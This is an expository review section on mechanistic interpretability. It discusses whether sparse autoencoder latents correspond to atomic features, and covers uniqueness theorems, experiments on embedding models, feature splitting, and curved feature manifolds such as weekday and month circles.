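No dictionary has passed all three tests for canonical units, so one might settle for a less demanding idea of an atom. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call a unit atomic if an explanation assigns credit to it directly, without breaking it down further. "Einstein" could be atomic in an explanation of why a model continued a sentence about relativity, and compound in an explanation of why it also mentioned Germany. Such a unit resembles a simple of a kind, except that the researcher's choice of explanation determines the kind.

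Their benchmark has five criteria. Different latents should represent different concepts, every concept should have a latent, each latent should represent only one concept, no latent should go unused, and few should be active at once. None of these requires a latent to be indivisible. The six latents for colours and shapes could satisfy the first four, and so could the nine for combinations, depending on which concepts we want to explain. The nine do slightly better on the fifth, because a coloured shape activates only one of them but two of the six.

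Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 sparse autoencoders, with particular attention to *dominant* latents, those that account for the largest share of total activation. A language model read an explanation of a latent and tried to rank three texts by how strongly they activated it. It got the whole order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest, compared with about 17% by chance. The difference is small, and two of the seven types of autoencoder showed no significant deficit, but one might have expected the latents that account for the most activation to be the clearest.

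The dominant latents were also more redundant. In the median autoencoder, they had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average latent, where a near-duplicate is another latent whose decoder direction has a similarity of at least 0.7. Some of these pairs divide a single direction between different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call *feature sharding*. In one dictionary for Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in a sample of text, but only seven times together. When the researchers added each direction to the model's activations at places where neither latent was normally active, the two had similar effects on the next word. A larger dictionary could gain many latents in this way without finding any new components of the model's activations.

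## Can a representation be shown to have atomic features?

Sparse autoencoders of different sizes learn different latents, as do those that differ only in random seed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that we should expect these differences even if a fixed set of basic features exists, as long as the autoencoders' dictionaries are too small to hold the whole set. They prove that under certain conditions a representation has only one economical dictionary, and they look for signs of such a dictionary in two models.

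### How sparsity singles out a set of axes

A plane has no preferred axes if all we know is that activations lie somewhere in it. But suppose every activation lies on either the horizontal axis or the diagonal. With horizontal and vertical axes, we need two numbers to describe an activation on the diagonal. If we replace the vertical axis with the diagonal, we need only one number for any activation. So if a dictionary has two entries and may use only one at a time, its entries must lie along those two lines.

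Suppose each activation combines two directions from a longer list, called a dictionary. Activations that combine the first and second directions fill one plane, and those that combine the first and third fill another. One plane alone isn't enough to identify the two directions that span it, but the two planes meet in a line along the first direction. Any other dictionary of the same size that describes each activation with two entries must produce the same planes, and therefore the same lines where they meet.

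Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved that a dictionary with more entries than dimensions is unique, apart from the order and scale of its entries, if enough inputs use each combination of entries. For 100 entries used three at a time, their theorem requires 646,800 inputs, four for each possible combination. It also assumes that any rival dictionary meets certain conditions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, showed that without those conditions, 646,800 randomly drawn inputs are still enough with probability 1. They also showed how to construct a single set of inputs guaranteed to work for every suitable dictionary, but in this example it would have about 78 billion members.

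Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, allowed for a little noise and for a dictionary that is too large. They also showed that the inputs need not include every combination of entries. For example, 100 entries can be arranged in a ten-by-ten grid, with each input using the ten entries in one row or column. By their formula, a dictionary of 110 entries that describes these inputs well must contain close approximations to at least 90 of the original 100. However, the proof requires more than a hundred trillion inputs for each row and column, which nobody could collect, so these theorems show only what sparsity could settle in principle.

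### The uniqueness theorem

Peng and colleagues start from a postulate about the vector f(x) that a model produces for an input x:

f(x) = Az(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + …

The columns of the matrix A are M directions of length 1. The strengths in z(x) are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any one input. M is the dictionary's size and K is its description length.

The directions must also satisfy

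‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries, where γ is a fixed number above zero. Mathematicians call this the lower restricted isometry property. Two descriptions that each use at most K atoms differ in at most 2K strengths, so the condition ensures that different descriptions never give the same vector. The triangle of three features in a plane meets the condition for K = 1, with γ about 0.71. It fails for K = 2, because the three arrows added together give zero.

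The condition ensures that some procedure can recover the strengths from the vector, but that procedure might be more complicated than a sparse autoencoder's encoder. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that when features are read with weighted sums alone, the number of neurons needed in the worst case grows with K² instead of K, ignoring logarithmic factors. Adding a bias and an activation function hardly helps. A network could therefore satisfy the postulate and still have features that a sparse autoencoder misreads.

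The theorem's last assumption, *richness*, is that every set of K atoms occurs together and in varied proportions. If "cat" were always exactly twice as strong as "music" when the two occurred together, their combinations would all lie on one line, and a single entry could replace both. Formally, no finite collection of smaller subspaces may contain all the inputs that use a given set of atoms.

Suppose these conditions hold, and a second dictionary also describes every input exactly and has directions that meet the isometry condition. Then its description length is at least K. If it has M entries and description length K, it is the same as the first dictionary, except perhaps for the order of its entries. If it has fewer than M entries, describing some input takes at least 2K of them. Peng and colleagues used AI to complete the proofs and checked them in the proof language Lean.

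The proof starts with any K atoms and their span, the subspace they generate. The rival has description length k, so it describes each input in this span with one of finitely many sets of k entries. Each set can account only for inputs in some subspace of the span. By richness, finitely many smaller subspaces can't contain all the inputs, so one set must account for the whole span. The span has K dimensions and k entries generate at most k dimensions, so k is at least K.

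If the rival has M entries and uses K at a time, each span of K atoms must also be the span of K rival entries. If two sets of K atoms share exactly one atom, their spans intersect in the line through that atom. The matching rival spans intersect in the same line, which must be the line through one of the rival's entries, so every atom has a counterpart in the rival.

Given a rival with fewer entries, we can link each atom to the entries needed to rebuild it. Any group of up to 2K atoms links to at least as many entries as it has members, because fewer entries couldn't generate that many independent directions. If k is less than 2K, any group of up to K atoms links to fewer than 2K entries, because one set of k entries is enough to rebuild them all. Peng and colleagues show that these two facts allow every atom to have its own entry. Their argument builds on Hall's marriage theorem, which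 gives the condition for pairing each member of one group with a different member of another. The rival therefore has at least M entries unless k is at least 2K.

This is a strong conclusion, but richness is a demanding assumption. A dictionary with 131,072 entries used 128 at a time has about 10^439 possible combinations, and many of them would make no sense. No input has the feature "dog" without "animal", for instance, so a hierarchy of features violates richness. When K is 2 or more, richness also requires infinitely many inputs, because with finitely many, a dictionary could give each input its own entry and use only one at a time. The theorem also does not rule out dictionaries with more than M entries and a description length of K or more, which may contain any number of compounds.

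An atom here is a unit of the most economical description of the inputs, so again it may have parts. Suppose that every input is a single coloured shape, drawn from the three colours and three shapes in Leask and colleagues' example. The nine combinations satisfy the postulate with K = 1, and they are rich because each of them occurs. The six colours and shapes also describe every input, using two entries each time, which is exactly the 2K that the theorem allows a smaller dictionary. But they aren't rich, since no input is both red and blue. By the theorem, "blue square" is therefore an atom and "blue" is not, even though "blue" is part of the content of "blue square". If the inputs instead contained every pair of the six features in varied proportions, the six would be the atoms.

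### Which atoms a small dictionary finds

Nobody knows how many atoms a real model has, if it has any. Under Peng and colleagues' *recovery principle*, a dictionary too small to hold every atom still recovers some of them, starting with the most frequent, and larger dictionaries recover more.

They illustrate it with someone who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. If this person had a tiny vocabulary, it might include the single word "sidewalktree". Describing a tree on its own would then take both that word and a second one, such as "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk. "Tree" and "sidewalk" would be a better pair, as long as trees and sidewalks sometimes occur apart.

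The theorem assumes that every atom sometimes occurs without any other given atom and that strengths vary over a continuous range. The dictionary must be allowed K entries per input, and its error must be within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. It then recovers atom i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

Here pᵢ is the probability that atom i is active, T(m) is the combined probability of all atoms except the m most frequent, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M.

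The theory allows K entries to avoid the problem with the blue squares, where combinations were favored because they used less total strength. A dictionary that may use K entries gains nothing by using fewer, but nobody knows K for a real model.

The guarantee is also weak. If the i-th most frequent atom has a probability proportional to 1/i², the atoms after the m-th have a combined probability proportional to about 1/m. For a dictionary of m entries, the theorem therefore covers roughly the first √m atoms, up to a constant factor, which is on the order of 100 atoms when m is 10,000. Peng and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on artificial data recovered a much larger share of the atoms.

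Hierarchies need a separate theorem, because a child feature never occurs without its parent. Peng and colleagues consider families of one parent and two children, such as "pet", "dog" and "cat". For families that are frequent enough, a large dictionary has three latents that are active on nearly the same inputs as the three atoms. Their directions are less certain. If "pet" and "dog" are both present with strength 1, then

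pet + dog = 1.5 × pet + (dog − 0.5 × pet)

The two sides use the same number of entries, and switching between them doesn't change which inputs activate which latent. We can therefore use the theory to identify the inputs for "pet" and "dog" without determining what is left of "dog" when "pet" is taken away.

### Tests on two embedding models

An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector. Peng and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on about 90 million such vectors from each of two models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, each twice the size of the one before. The number of latents allowed per input rose with dictionary size, from 32 to 128.

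The first prediction is that many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues matched latents one to one and counted a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, about 70% of directions had a match in all five larger dictionaries. They also repeated the test for some dictionaries with 128 latents allowed per input:

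| Latents in the smaller dictionary | Gemini, original setting | Nemotron, original setting | Gemini, 128 per input | Nemotron, 128 per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% |

The 70% figure therefore comes from a dictionary size that gives a relatively high share. The share is lower for the dictionaries with 32,768 latents, even though they had only two larger dictionaries to match. But chance is very unlikely to explain even the lowest of these figures, because random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never have a similarity as high as 0.7. The results are evidence against the idea that larger dictionaries just replace broad latents with narrower ones.

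Persistent latents also tend to be more frequent, as the theory predicts. In dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more frequent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. But frequent patterns give any method more examples to learn from, so this would probably be true even without atoms.

Compounds can persist too, which is a more serious problem. If "pet" and "cat" have perpendicular directions, the direction halfway between them has a similarity of about 0.707 to each, just enough for a match. A latent for "pet and cat" in one dictionary would therefore match a latent for "cat" alone in another. Comparing activations instead of directions doesn't help in this case, because the two latents are active on the same inputs. When activations were compared, the shares at 4,096 latents were 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

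Peng and colleagues ran the same kind of test on artificial data with known atoms. When the atoms were independent and the number of active latents was right, 94% to 96% of latents persisted by activation, even with a stricter threshold of 0.8. Far fewer persist with real embeddings. This might be because the sparsity setting is wrong or some atoms are too rare to learn reliably, but it might also be because the embeddings don't consist entirely of atoms.

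The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different data share latents. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of directions had a match in a dictionary trained on another collection. They compared this with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. Usually about 1% of principal components had a match, and never more than 15%. Similarity between the collections therefore doesn't make every method return the same directions. But principal components are a weak comparison, because they must be perpendicular and because small changes in the data can rotate components that explain similar amounts of variation. A method that groups similar texts without assuming atoms would have been a harder test.

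To test the third prediction, that large dictionaries contain both parents and children, the researchers used three known hierarchies: words grouped by their first one or two letters, cities by country and continent, and species by biological classification. For each category, they chose the single latent that identified it best in half of the data, then scored that latent on the other half. Average scores at every level were highest for dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Some improvement is unsurprising because a larger dictionary offers more latents to choose from, but the broad categories would have scored worse if splitting had permanently eliminated their latents.

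The researchers could identify a city's continent reliably only when they embedded a question asking what continent the city was in. When they embedded the city's name alone, dictionaries of every size failed to identify the continent reliably.

Peng and colleagues also compared the two models' latents by their activations, because their vectors lie in different spaces and can't be compared. About 11,000 latents in the largest Gemini dictionary had a correlation of at least 0.7 with a latent in the largest Nemotron dictionary, and about 27,000 had one of at least 0.5. Matched latents included one for mechanical bearings and one for trade tariffs. Peng and colleagues suggest that different models may share "platonic" atoms, which would be basic features of the world or of human writing. But 11,000 is only about 8% of the dictionary, and the matched share generally fell as dictionaries grew.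 Both dictionaries also came from nearly the same texts, so the matches may partly reflect that overlap.

### Pets, dogs and cats

The theory still has to explain why broad latents sometimes disappear as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues attribute this to *molecules*, latents whose directions combine several atoms. Suppose a model has perpendicular atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Half of its inputs are about a dog and have the vector pet + dog, and the other half are about a cat and have the vector pet + cat.

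If the dictionary can spare one latent for this family, the best direction is (2 × pet + dog + cat)/√6. It is active for both animals and reconstructs both as

pet + ½dog + ½cat

With one latent, the dictionary records that there is a pet but not which one. With two latents, the best directions are (pet + dog)/√2 and (pet + cat)/√2. Each input can be reconstructed perfectly from just one of them, but no latent is active for all pets. With three latents, the dictionary can have one for each atom (pet, dog and cat), so it can again include a general "pet" latent.

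With these strengths, though, a third latent doesn't help, because two already reconstruct everything. It becomes useful when the strengths vary independently. For example, the vector pet + ½cat doesn't lie along (pet + cat)/√2. The best reconstruction from that direction alone is ¾pet + ¾cat, while separate latents for "pet" and "cat" give the exact vector. This requires two active latents, so if the sparsity setting is too strict, the broad latent may not return, no matter how large the dictionary is.

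Latents for words beginning with "a" in the Gemini dictionaries followed this pattern. In the 512-latent dictionary, one latent was active on 88% to 100% of the test words in each of the groups starting with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". In the 2,048-latent dictionary, the best latent for "a" still covered all the "ah" words but only 24% of the "ab" words, and other latents specialised in "ab", "ap" and "as". In the 131,072-latent dictionary, a single latent again covered at least 93% of each group, and there were also narrower latents for the separate letter pairs.

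The larger dictionary could also have four times as many active latents per input, which may matter more than its size. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents as well, the dip disappeared. They conclude that an overly strict sparsity setting may be the main cause of splitting. This result fits the theory, but it weakens the evidence that dictionary size alone makes a broad feature disappear and return.

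The molecular analysis also can't show that the largest dictionary contains atoms, because it uses that dictionary's latents as the atoms. For instance, it describes a "transform" latent in the dictionary of 4,096 as a mixture of latents for the word itself, the *Transformers* franchise, electrical transformers, change and geometric transformations. This plausibly explains a confusing latent, but the same method describes each prefix latent in the largest dictionary as a single atom, and that result is true by construction.

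In the meta-autoencoder experiment, Leask and colleagues rebuilt the latents of a large dictionary from a smaller one, while Peng and colleagues rebuilt the latents of small dictionaries from a larger one. Since both procedures can succeed, rebuilding one dictionary from another doesn't show which dictionary's latents are parts of the other's.

The overlap between latents' directions provides somewhat better evidence. Latents that share an ingredient should have similar directions, and separating out the ingredient should remove the similarity. Among the Gemini latents for "a" and for pairs of letters beginning with "a", the median similarity fell from 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 to 0.008 in the dictionary of 131,072. We would expect this drop if compounds had broken up, at least in this one family, but it doesn't rule out further division in a still larger dictionary.

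### What would count against the theory?

The experiments test consequences of the postulate, and other theories could have the same consequences. Klindt and colleagues offer an independent reason to expect the linear part of the postulate. If hidden variables generate the data, and a network learns to classify the data perfectly, then under further assumptions its activations must be a linear function of those variables. But they acknowledge that the existence of such variables is somewhat controversial. Someone who doubts that there are basic features could also reasonably doubt that these variables exist.

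The evidence is also limited to embeddings, each of which summarises a whole text. A chat model's inner layers must support the next step of a computation, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing them next. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a different theory of atoms to layers of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. More than 99.8% of the atoms it found met the theory's condition for uniqueness, compared with 68.2% of features and 0.5% of neurons. Meeting this condition is weaker evidence than finding the same atoms again with different data or a different dictionary size.

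As it stands, the theory of Peng and colleagues is hard to refute. They predict that "many" latents will persist but don't specify how many, so the 30% that didn't persist at the best size don't clearly count against the theory. A latent that disappears might have been a molecule rather than an atom, and a broad latent that never returns might need a larger dictionary or a different sparsity setting. One proposal is to choose the sparsity at which directions overlap least, but low overlap would then not be independent evidence for atoms, because the researcher would have selected for it.

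A fair test would fix the sparsity rule and the frequency range in advance. It would count against the theory if frequent latents that had matched across several sizes kept disappearing from larger dictionaries, or if broad features split and never returned despite ample room and enough active latents. It would also count against the theory if equally accurate dictionaries of the same size contained different frequent features. In Gemini, changing the seed left 87% of latents matched at size 4,096 but only 54.5% at size 32,768, which is compatible with the theory only if most of the mismatches are rare features. If many latents in the largest dictionary satisfied equations like the one for blue squares, that would count against the supposed atoms.

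Some splitting may instead come from giving each latent a single direction. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove that this can cause splitting when a feature has two or more dimensions. Adding latents would then approximate the feature more closely without finding its parts. Peng and colleagues reply that small sets of atomic features can produce curved patterns, so a curve in a model's activations would not be enough to rule out atomic features.

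## Can a curve or surface be the smallest unit?

Even if atomic features can produce curves, some curves may be single units that need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define such units and look for them in language models.

### Features that do not split

Engels and colleagues treat a feature as one or more numbers that depend on the input, so one can plot the values of a two-number feature as points in a plane. Such a feature is *reducible* if one can rotate and shift the axes so that its new coordinates, a and b, meet one of two conditions:

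p(a, b) = p(a)p(b)

p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b)

The first condition is that a and b are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be. The second is that the feature is a mixture, meaning that a share w of the points, with w between 0 and 1, has b fixed at zero and the rest lie elsewhere. A feature for dog breeds with a separate axis for each breed is an example. If no choice of axes meets either condition, the feature is *irreducible*.

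Points spread evenly around a circle are irreducible. Their coordinates are not independent, because a point at the far right must have a height of zero, and this dependence remains however the axes are rotated. The circle is not a mixture either, because a straight line meets it in at most two points. Real activations rarely fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues treat irreducibility as a matter of degree and use two scores. One measures the least information the coordinates carry about each other across all rotations, and the other measures how many points fit in a narrow band around a line.

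To find candidates, they sorted the latents of GPT-2 sparse autoencoders into 1,000 clusters, mostly by the similarity of their directions, and examined what each cluster reconstructed. The days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores combined. Each cluster usually varied most in the strength of the feature, which sets the circle's radius, so the overall shape is more like a cone.

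A model can represent the days of the week on a circle without using that circle to calculate with days. On 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?", GPT-2 got 8 right, about what guessing would give, while Mistral 7B got 31 and Llama 3 8B got 29. To test whether the latter two models use their circles, researchers moved the representation of the starting day to another day's place on a fitted circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried positions inside and outside Mistral's circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle around the circle.

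The seven weekdays, however, are only seven points, the corners of a heptagon. A line through two corners contains two-sevenths of the points, so strictly by the definition the weekdays are a mixture. It therefore matters whether the model also uses the space between the corners. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral places "very early on Tuesday" closer to Monday and "very late on Tuesday" closer to Wednesday, which suggests a continuous variable. They found few other interpretable examples and don't know whether this is because few exist.

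An irreducible feature is a simple in the sense that it has no independent or mutually exclusive features as parts. It isn't a simple if subspaces count as parts, because the plane it lies in contains lines.

### Dividing a circle

Suppose an autoencoder has n latents, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and only one may be active at a time. Each latent covers an arc that extends π/n radians on either side of its direction. For a point at angle θ from that direction, the best reconstruction has strength cos θ and squared error sin² θ. Averaging over the arc gives

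mean squared error = 1/2 − (n/4π) sin(2π/n) ≈ π²/(3n²)

The error is 0.18 with 4 latents, 0.050 with 8 and 0.0057 with 24. Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter, but no finite number brings it to zero, so dividing every arc again always reduces it further. Yet two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, describe the whole circle exactly.

An autoencoder can get close to this solution with four latents that point right, up, left and down, if two may be active at once. The reconstruction is then perfect, but a penalty on total strength still favours more latents. If each point is rebuilt exactly from its two nearest latents, the average total strength is

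(n/π) tan(π/n)

This is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. Training can therefore keep dividing the circle after reconstruction is already perfect, although the gains soon become tiny.

If every arc counts as a feature, the circle resembles gunk, with no smallest arc. "Tuesday" contains "Tuesday morning", which contains "early Tuesday morning", and so on. The circle isn't strictly gunk, because the network's numbers have finite precision and the divisions eventually end. The error formula describes how well straight pieces approximate a curve. It doesn't show that the network has arcs as parts, just as the better fit of a polygon with more sides doesn't show that a circle is made of sides.

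"Extended simple" is the better description if the network treats the circle as one variable. The arcs of the weekday circle would then be values of that variable, not parts of it, just as 20 and 21 degrees are values of temperature. The best evidence for this would be an operation that acts on the whole circle at once. Adding two days is the same rotation from any starting day, so a model that rotated the circle would not need a separate rule for each day. The interventions by Engels and colleagues show that the position on the circle affects the answer, but they don't show that the model computes the answer by rotating the circle. A lookup table with an entry for each combination of starting day and number of days could respond to the interventions in much the same way.

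### Capture, tiling and dilution

Researchers call a curve or surface along which a concept varies continuously a *feature manifold*. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, start from a model in which an activation is a sum of points on a few manifolds:

x = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

Each mᵢ is a point on a different manifold, and only a few of the many manifolds contribute to any one input. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the model reduces to the familiar sum of directions. Bhalla and colleagues offer the model as a working assumption and do not claim that networks satisfy it.

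An autoencoder *captures* a manifold if the same small group of latents reconstructs every point on it. The group should be no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold spans, which is two for a circle, even though a circle is a one-dimensional curve. But in most autoencoders strengths can't be negative, so two latents reach only the wedge between their directions, and a circle around the origin needs at least three. The alternative is *tiling*, in which different latents cover different regions of the manifold. In the cleanest form, *shattering*, the regions barely overlap. In *dilution*, they overlap heavily, so several redundant latents cover each part of the manifold.

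Bhalla and colleagues studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B to show that manifolds matter to a real model. They varied one quantity at a time, such as the outside temperature, in an otherwise fixed sentence, and found smooth curves or surfaces for temperature, age, colour, dates and several other quantities. They then averaged the activations for each range of values, moved an activation in small steps from one average to the next, and recorded the model's next-word probabilities. As the activation moved towards higher temperatures, the likely words changed gradually from "freezing" to "burning". This is good evidence that the model uses the represented quantity, but weaker evidence that the curve is a single unit, because the words would also change gradually if several separate features faded in and out along the path.

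For a test with known answers, they built 48 artificial manifolds, including circles, spheres, doughnut shapes and spirals, and added points from four of them at a time in a 128-dimensional space. They trained autoencoders with 512 latents and varied how many could be active. Capture was best with about four active latents. With fewer, the manifolds shattered, and with many more, they became diluted. Even with four, capture can't have been complete, because four active latents shared among four manifolds leave one each, and most of the shapes span two or more dimensions.

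In Llama, five types of autoencoder all showed dilution. Reconstruction kept improving as the researchers added latents, even after the latents far outnumbered the dimensions each manifold spans. Individual latents responded to limited, overlapping stretches of a manifold. For calendar years, though, many latents responded to the last digit and so activated every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. This looks more like a division into ingredients than an arbitrary tiling. Over a run of complete decades, the digit and the decade are independent, so if each has its own set of dimensions, "year" is reducible under Engels and colleagues' definition.

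*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that latents in Gemma-2-2B tile the depth of nested brackets neatly, with one for depth zero and others that peak at particular depths, but form no orderly family for the size of numbers.

If a manifold is spread over many latents, a researcher needs a way to find the ones that belong together. Bhalla and colleagues record whether each latent is on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and fit a formula from physics, the Ising model:

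p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents i and j after accounting for all the others. The J values within a group are mostly positive under capture, because the latents are active together. They are mostly negative under shattering, because the latents exclude one another, and mixed under dilution. The method recovered the artificial manifolds. In Llama it found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody was looking for, which tracks measurement uncertainty in scientific writing.

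The similarity of directions, which Engels and colleagues had used to form clusters, did not reliably show which latents belonged together. That comparison involved only nine latents from three manifolds, too few to prove that clustering by direction fails in general. But the result makes sense, because latents that together span a plane can be perpendicular.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds explain why autoencoders trained on the same data learn different latents, since different sets of latents can tile the same curve equally well. They report that individual latents matched poorly across autoencoders, while the arrangement of points on a given manifold was much the same in all of them. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because any autoencoder that reconstructs the activations well must preserve the shape they form, whether or not the shape is a unit for the network.

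### Subspaces as units

Another approach is to make the unit larger from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the dictionary into blocks of b directions and choose the strengths to minimise

½‖x − Σ z_g D_g‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

The matrix D_g contains the directions in block g, and z_g lists their strengths, which may be negative. An active block incurs the same sparsity penalty however many of its directions it uses, and rotating the directions within a block changes nothing. The unit is therefore the subspace, with no preferred axes inside it. Block sparsity is designed to remove the preference for particular axes that sparsity creates in ordinary sparse autoencoders.

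On artificial mixtures of curves, surfaces and single directions, three versions of this method recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each ingredient, compared with about 53% for a standard autoencoder. In InceptionV1, the image classifier with curve-detecting neurons, a single block represented curves at every orientation. Researchers had previously seen this representation only in parts, because individual neurons and ordinary latents each covered a narrow range of angles.

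The curve block is more complex than a single circle. As a curve in the image turns through 360 degrees, one component of the representation goes round once, another twice and a third three times. These components account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Fel and colleagues suggest that the neurons that respond alike to a curve and its 180-degree rotation read the component that goes round twice. All the components depend on the same angle, so they are not statistically independent. But if different neurons read different components, the network uses them separately, which makes it harder to claim that the curve is a simple. A feature can therefore be irreducible by the definition of Engels and colleagues and still have parts with separate functions.

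Blocks also allow a version of the saturation test, in which the researcher gives each block more dimensions than a concept should need. In the vision model DINOv3, the average block seemed to use only about three dimensions, even when it had 16 available. But this figure is based on stable rank, a measure that gives little weight to a block's weaker dimensions. By another measure, effective rank, two of the three methods used about 10 of the 16. The typical concept in DINOv3 may therefore have about three strong dimensions, but no sharp limit. Fel and colleagues also doubt that block sparsity suits language without changes.

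### Can one manifold use up a dictionary?

If an autoencoder can always reduce its loss by tiling a common manifold more finely, it might do so at the expense of rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this as a problem of allocation. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then

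p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

where pᵢ is the frequency of feature i and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that feature when it has nᵢ latents. The best allocation puts each new latent wherever it reduces this total most. A feature that is either present or absent needs one latent, so if all features were like that, a larger dictionary would just add rarer ones.

Suppose the loss on a manifold falls in proportion to n^(−β), where n is the number of latents on it, and the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). The gain from the n-th latent on the manifold then shrinks like n^(−(1+β)), while the gain from finding the i-th feature shrinks like i^(−(1+α)). If β is smaller than α, the manifold's gains shrink more slowly, and it absorbs a growing share of the latents. In a simulation with α = 0.5, one common manifold and otherwise simple features, 100 million latents found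 only about 3 million features.

A short calculation shows where such a number comes from. With β = 0.05, the hundred-millionth latent on the manifold reduces the loss by

0.05 × (10⁸)^(−1.05) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰

Finding feature i reduces the loss by i^(−1.5), which falls to the reduction from adding another tile at about i = 2.9 million. Beyond that point, another tile reduces the loss more than another feature does. Someone counting latents would see 100 million in constant use and no saturation, although the data contained one manifold and a few million discoverable features.

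Real autoencoders may not behave this way. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on spheres of fixed radius in several dimensions, the autoencoders used thousands of latents on some spheres, with β around 0.05 for those in six to eight dimensions. When the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis, which is close to capture. The cones that Engels and colleagues found suggest that real manifolds vary in radius.

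The reason is probably geometric. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a straight boundary. On a circle of fixed radius, the boundary can cut off an arbitrarily small arc. But a boundary near enough to the centre to include any point at radius 0.5 cuts off an arc of at least 151 degrees at radius 2, so the latent can't be a narrow tile. If this is right, TopK autoencoders may lack this protection, because they compare latents with one another and can therefore select by angle at any radius. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and a variant with a threshold.

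They leave open whether real autoencoders waste latents in this way. They estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from public autoencoders for Gemma, whose latent frequencies fall off with an exponent between 0.57 and 0.74. But by their formula that exponent should equal 1 + α, which would make α negative, so the estimate is doubtful. They also looked for crowded latents and found that few in Gemma had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97. In the dictionary they examined closely, those neighbours were never active. This makes very fine tiling unlikely there, but the check would miss coarser tiling, because even twenty-four latents evenly spaced around a circle have neighbours with a similarity of only 0.966.

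### Curves made of atoms

The atomic theory explains curves differently, as patterns in how strongly several latents are active. Peng and colleagues took 12 month-related latents from their largest Gemini dictionary and recorded how strongly each was active for the 366 dates of a leap year. They plotted only these strengths, ignoring the latents' directions, and still found a curved pattern. The strengths of eight colour latents across 374 colours also formed a curved pattern.

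If each month is an atom with its own perpendicular direction, and only one is ever active at a time, all the months are equally far apart and have no order. But suppose a date in late January also activates "February" a little, and the other months overlap with their neighbors in the same way. January then ends up closer to February than to July, and the dates form a loop entirely because of which atoms are active together.

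This shows that curves are compatible with atoms, but not that these curves consist of atoms. If latents tiled a genuine circle with overlapping arcs, their strengths would also trace a loop. Peng and colleagues chose the latents by exploratory inspection, so the two examples don't show how many manifolds one could rebuild this way.

The directions that Peng and colleagues set aside could help decide between the two accounts. On a circle, opposite points cancel, so January plus July gives the same vector as April plus October. If the months are atoms with nearly perpendicular directions, the two sums differ. One could therefore check whether the directions of the month latents lie in a plane or spread over about 12 dimensions, and whether later layers can distinguish the two pairs. A plane would count against atoms under the theory's own isometry condition, because any three vectors in a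 plane are linearly dependent, which the condition forbids if inputs can use two or more atoms.

The answer could also lie between a set of atoms and a circle. Twelve equally long, perpendicular arrows arranged in a cycle have 18% of their variance in the component that goes round once, while a plain circle has all of it there. Overlapping activity raises the 18%, so the intermediate cases form a continuous range. The curve representation in InceptionV1 is one of them, at 59%.

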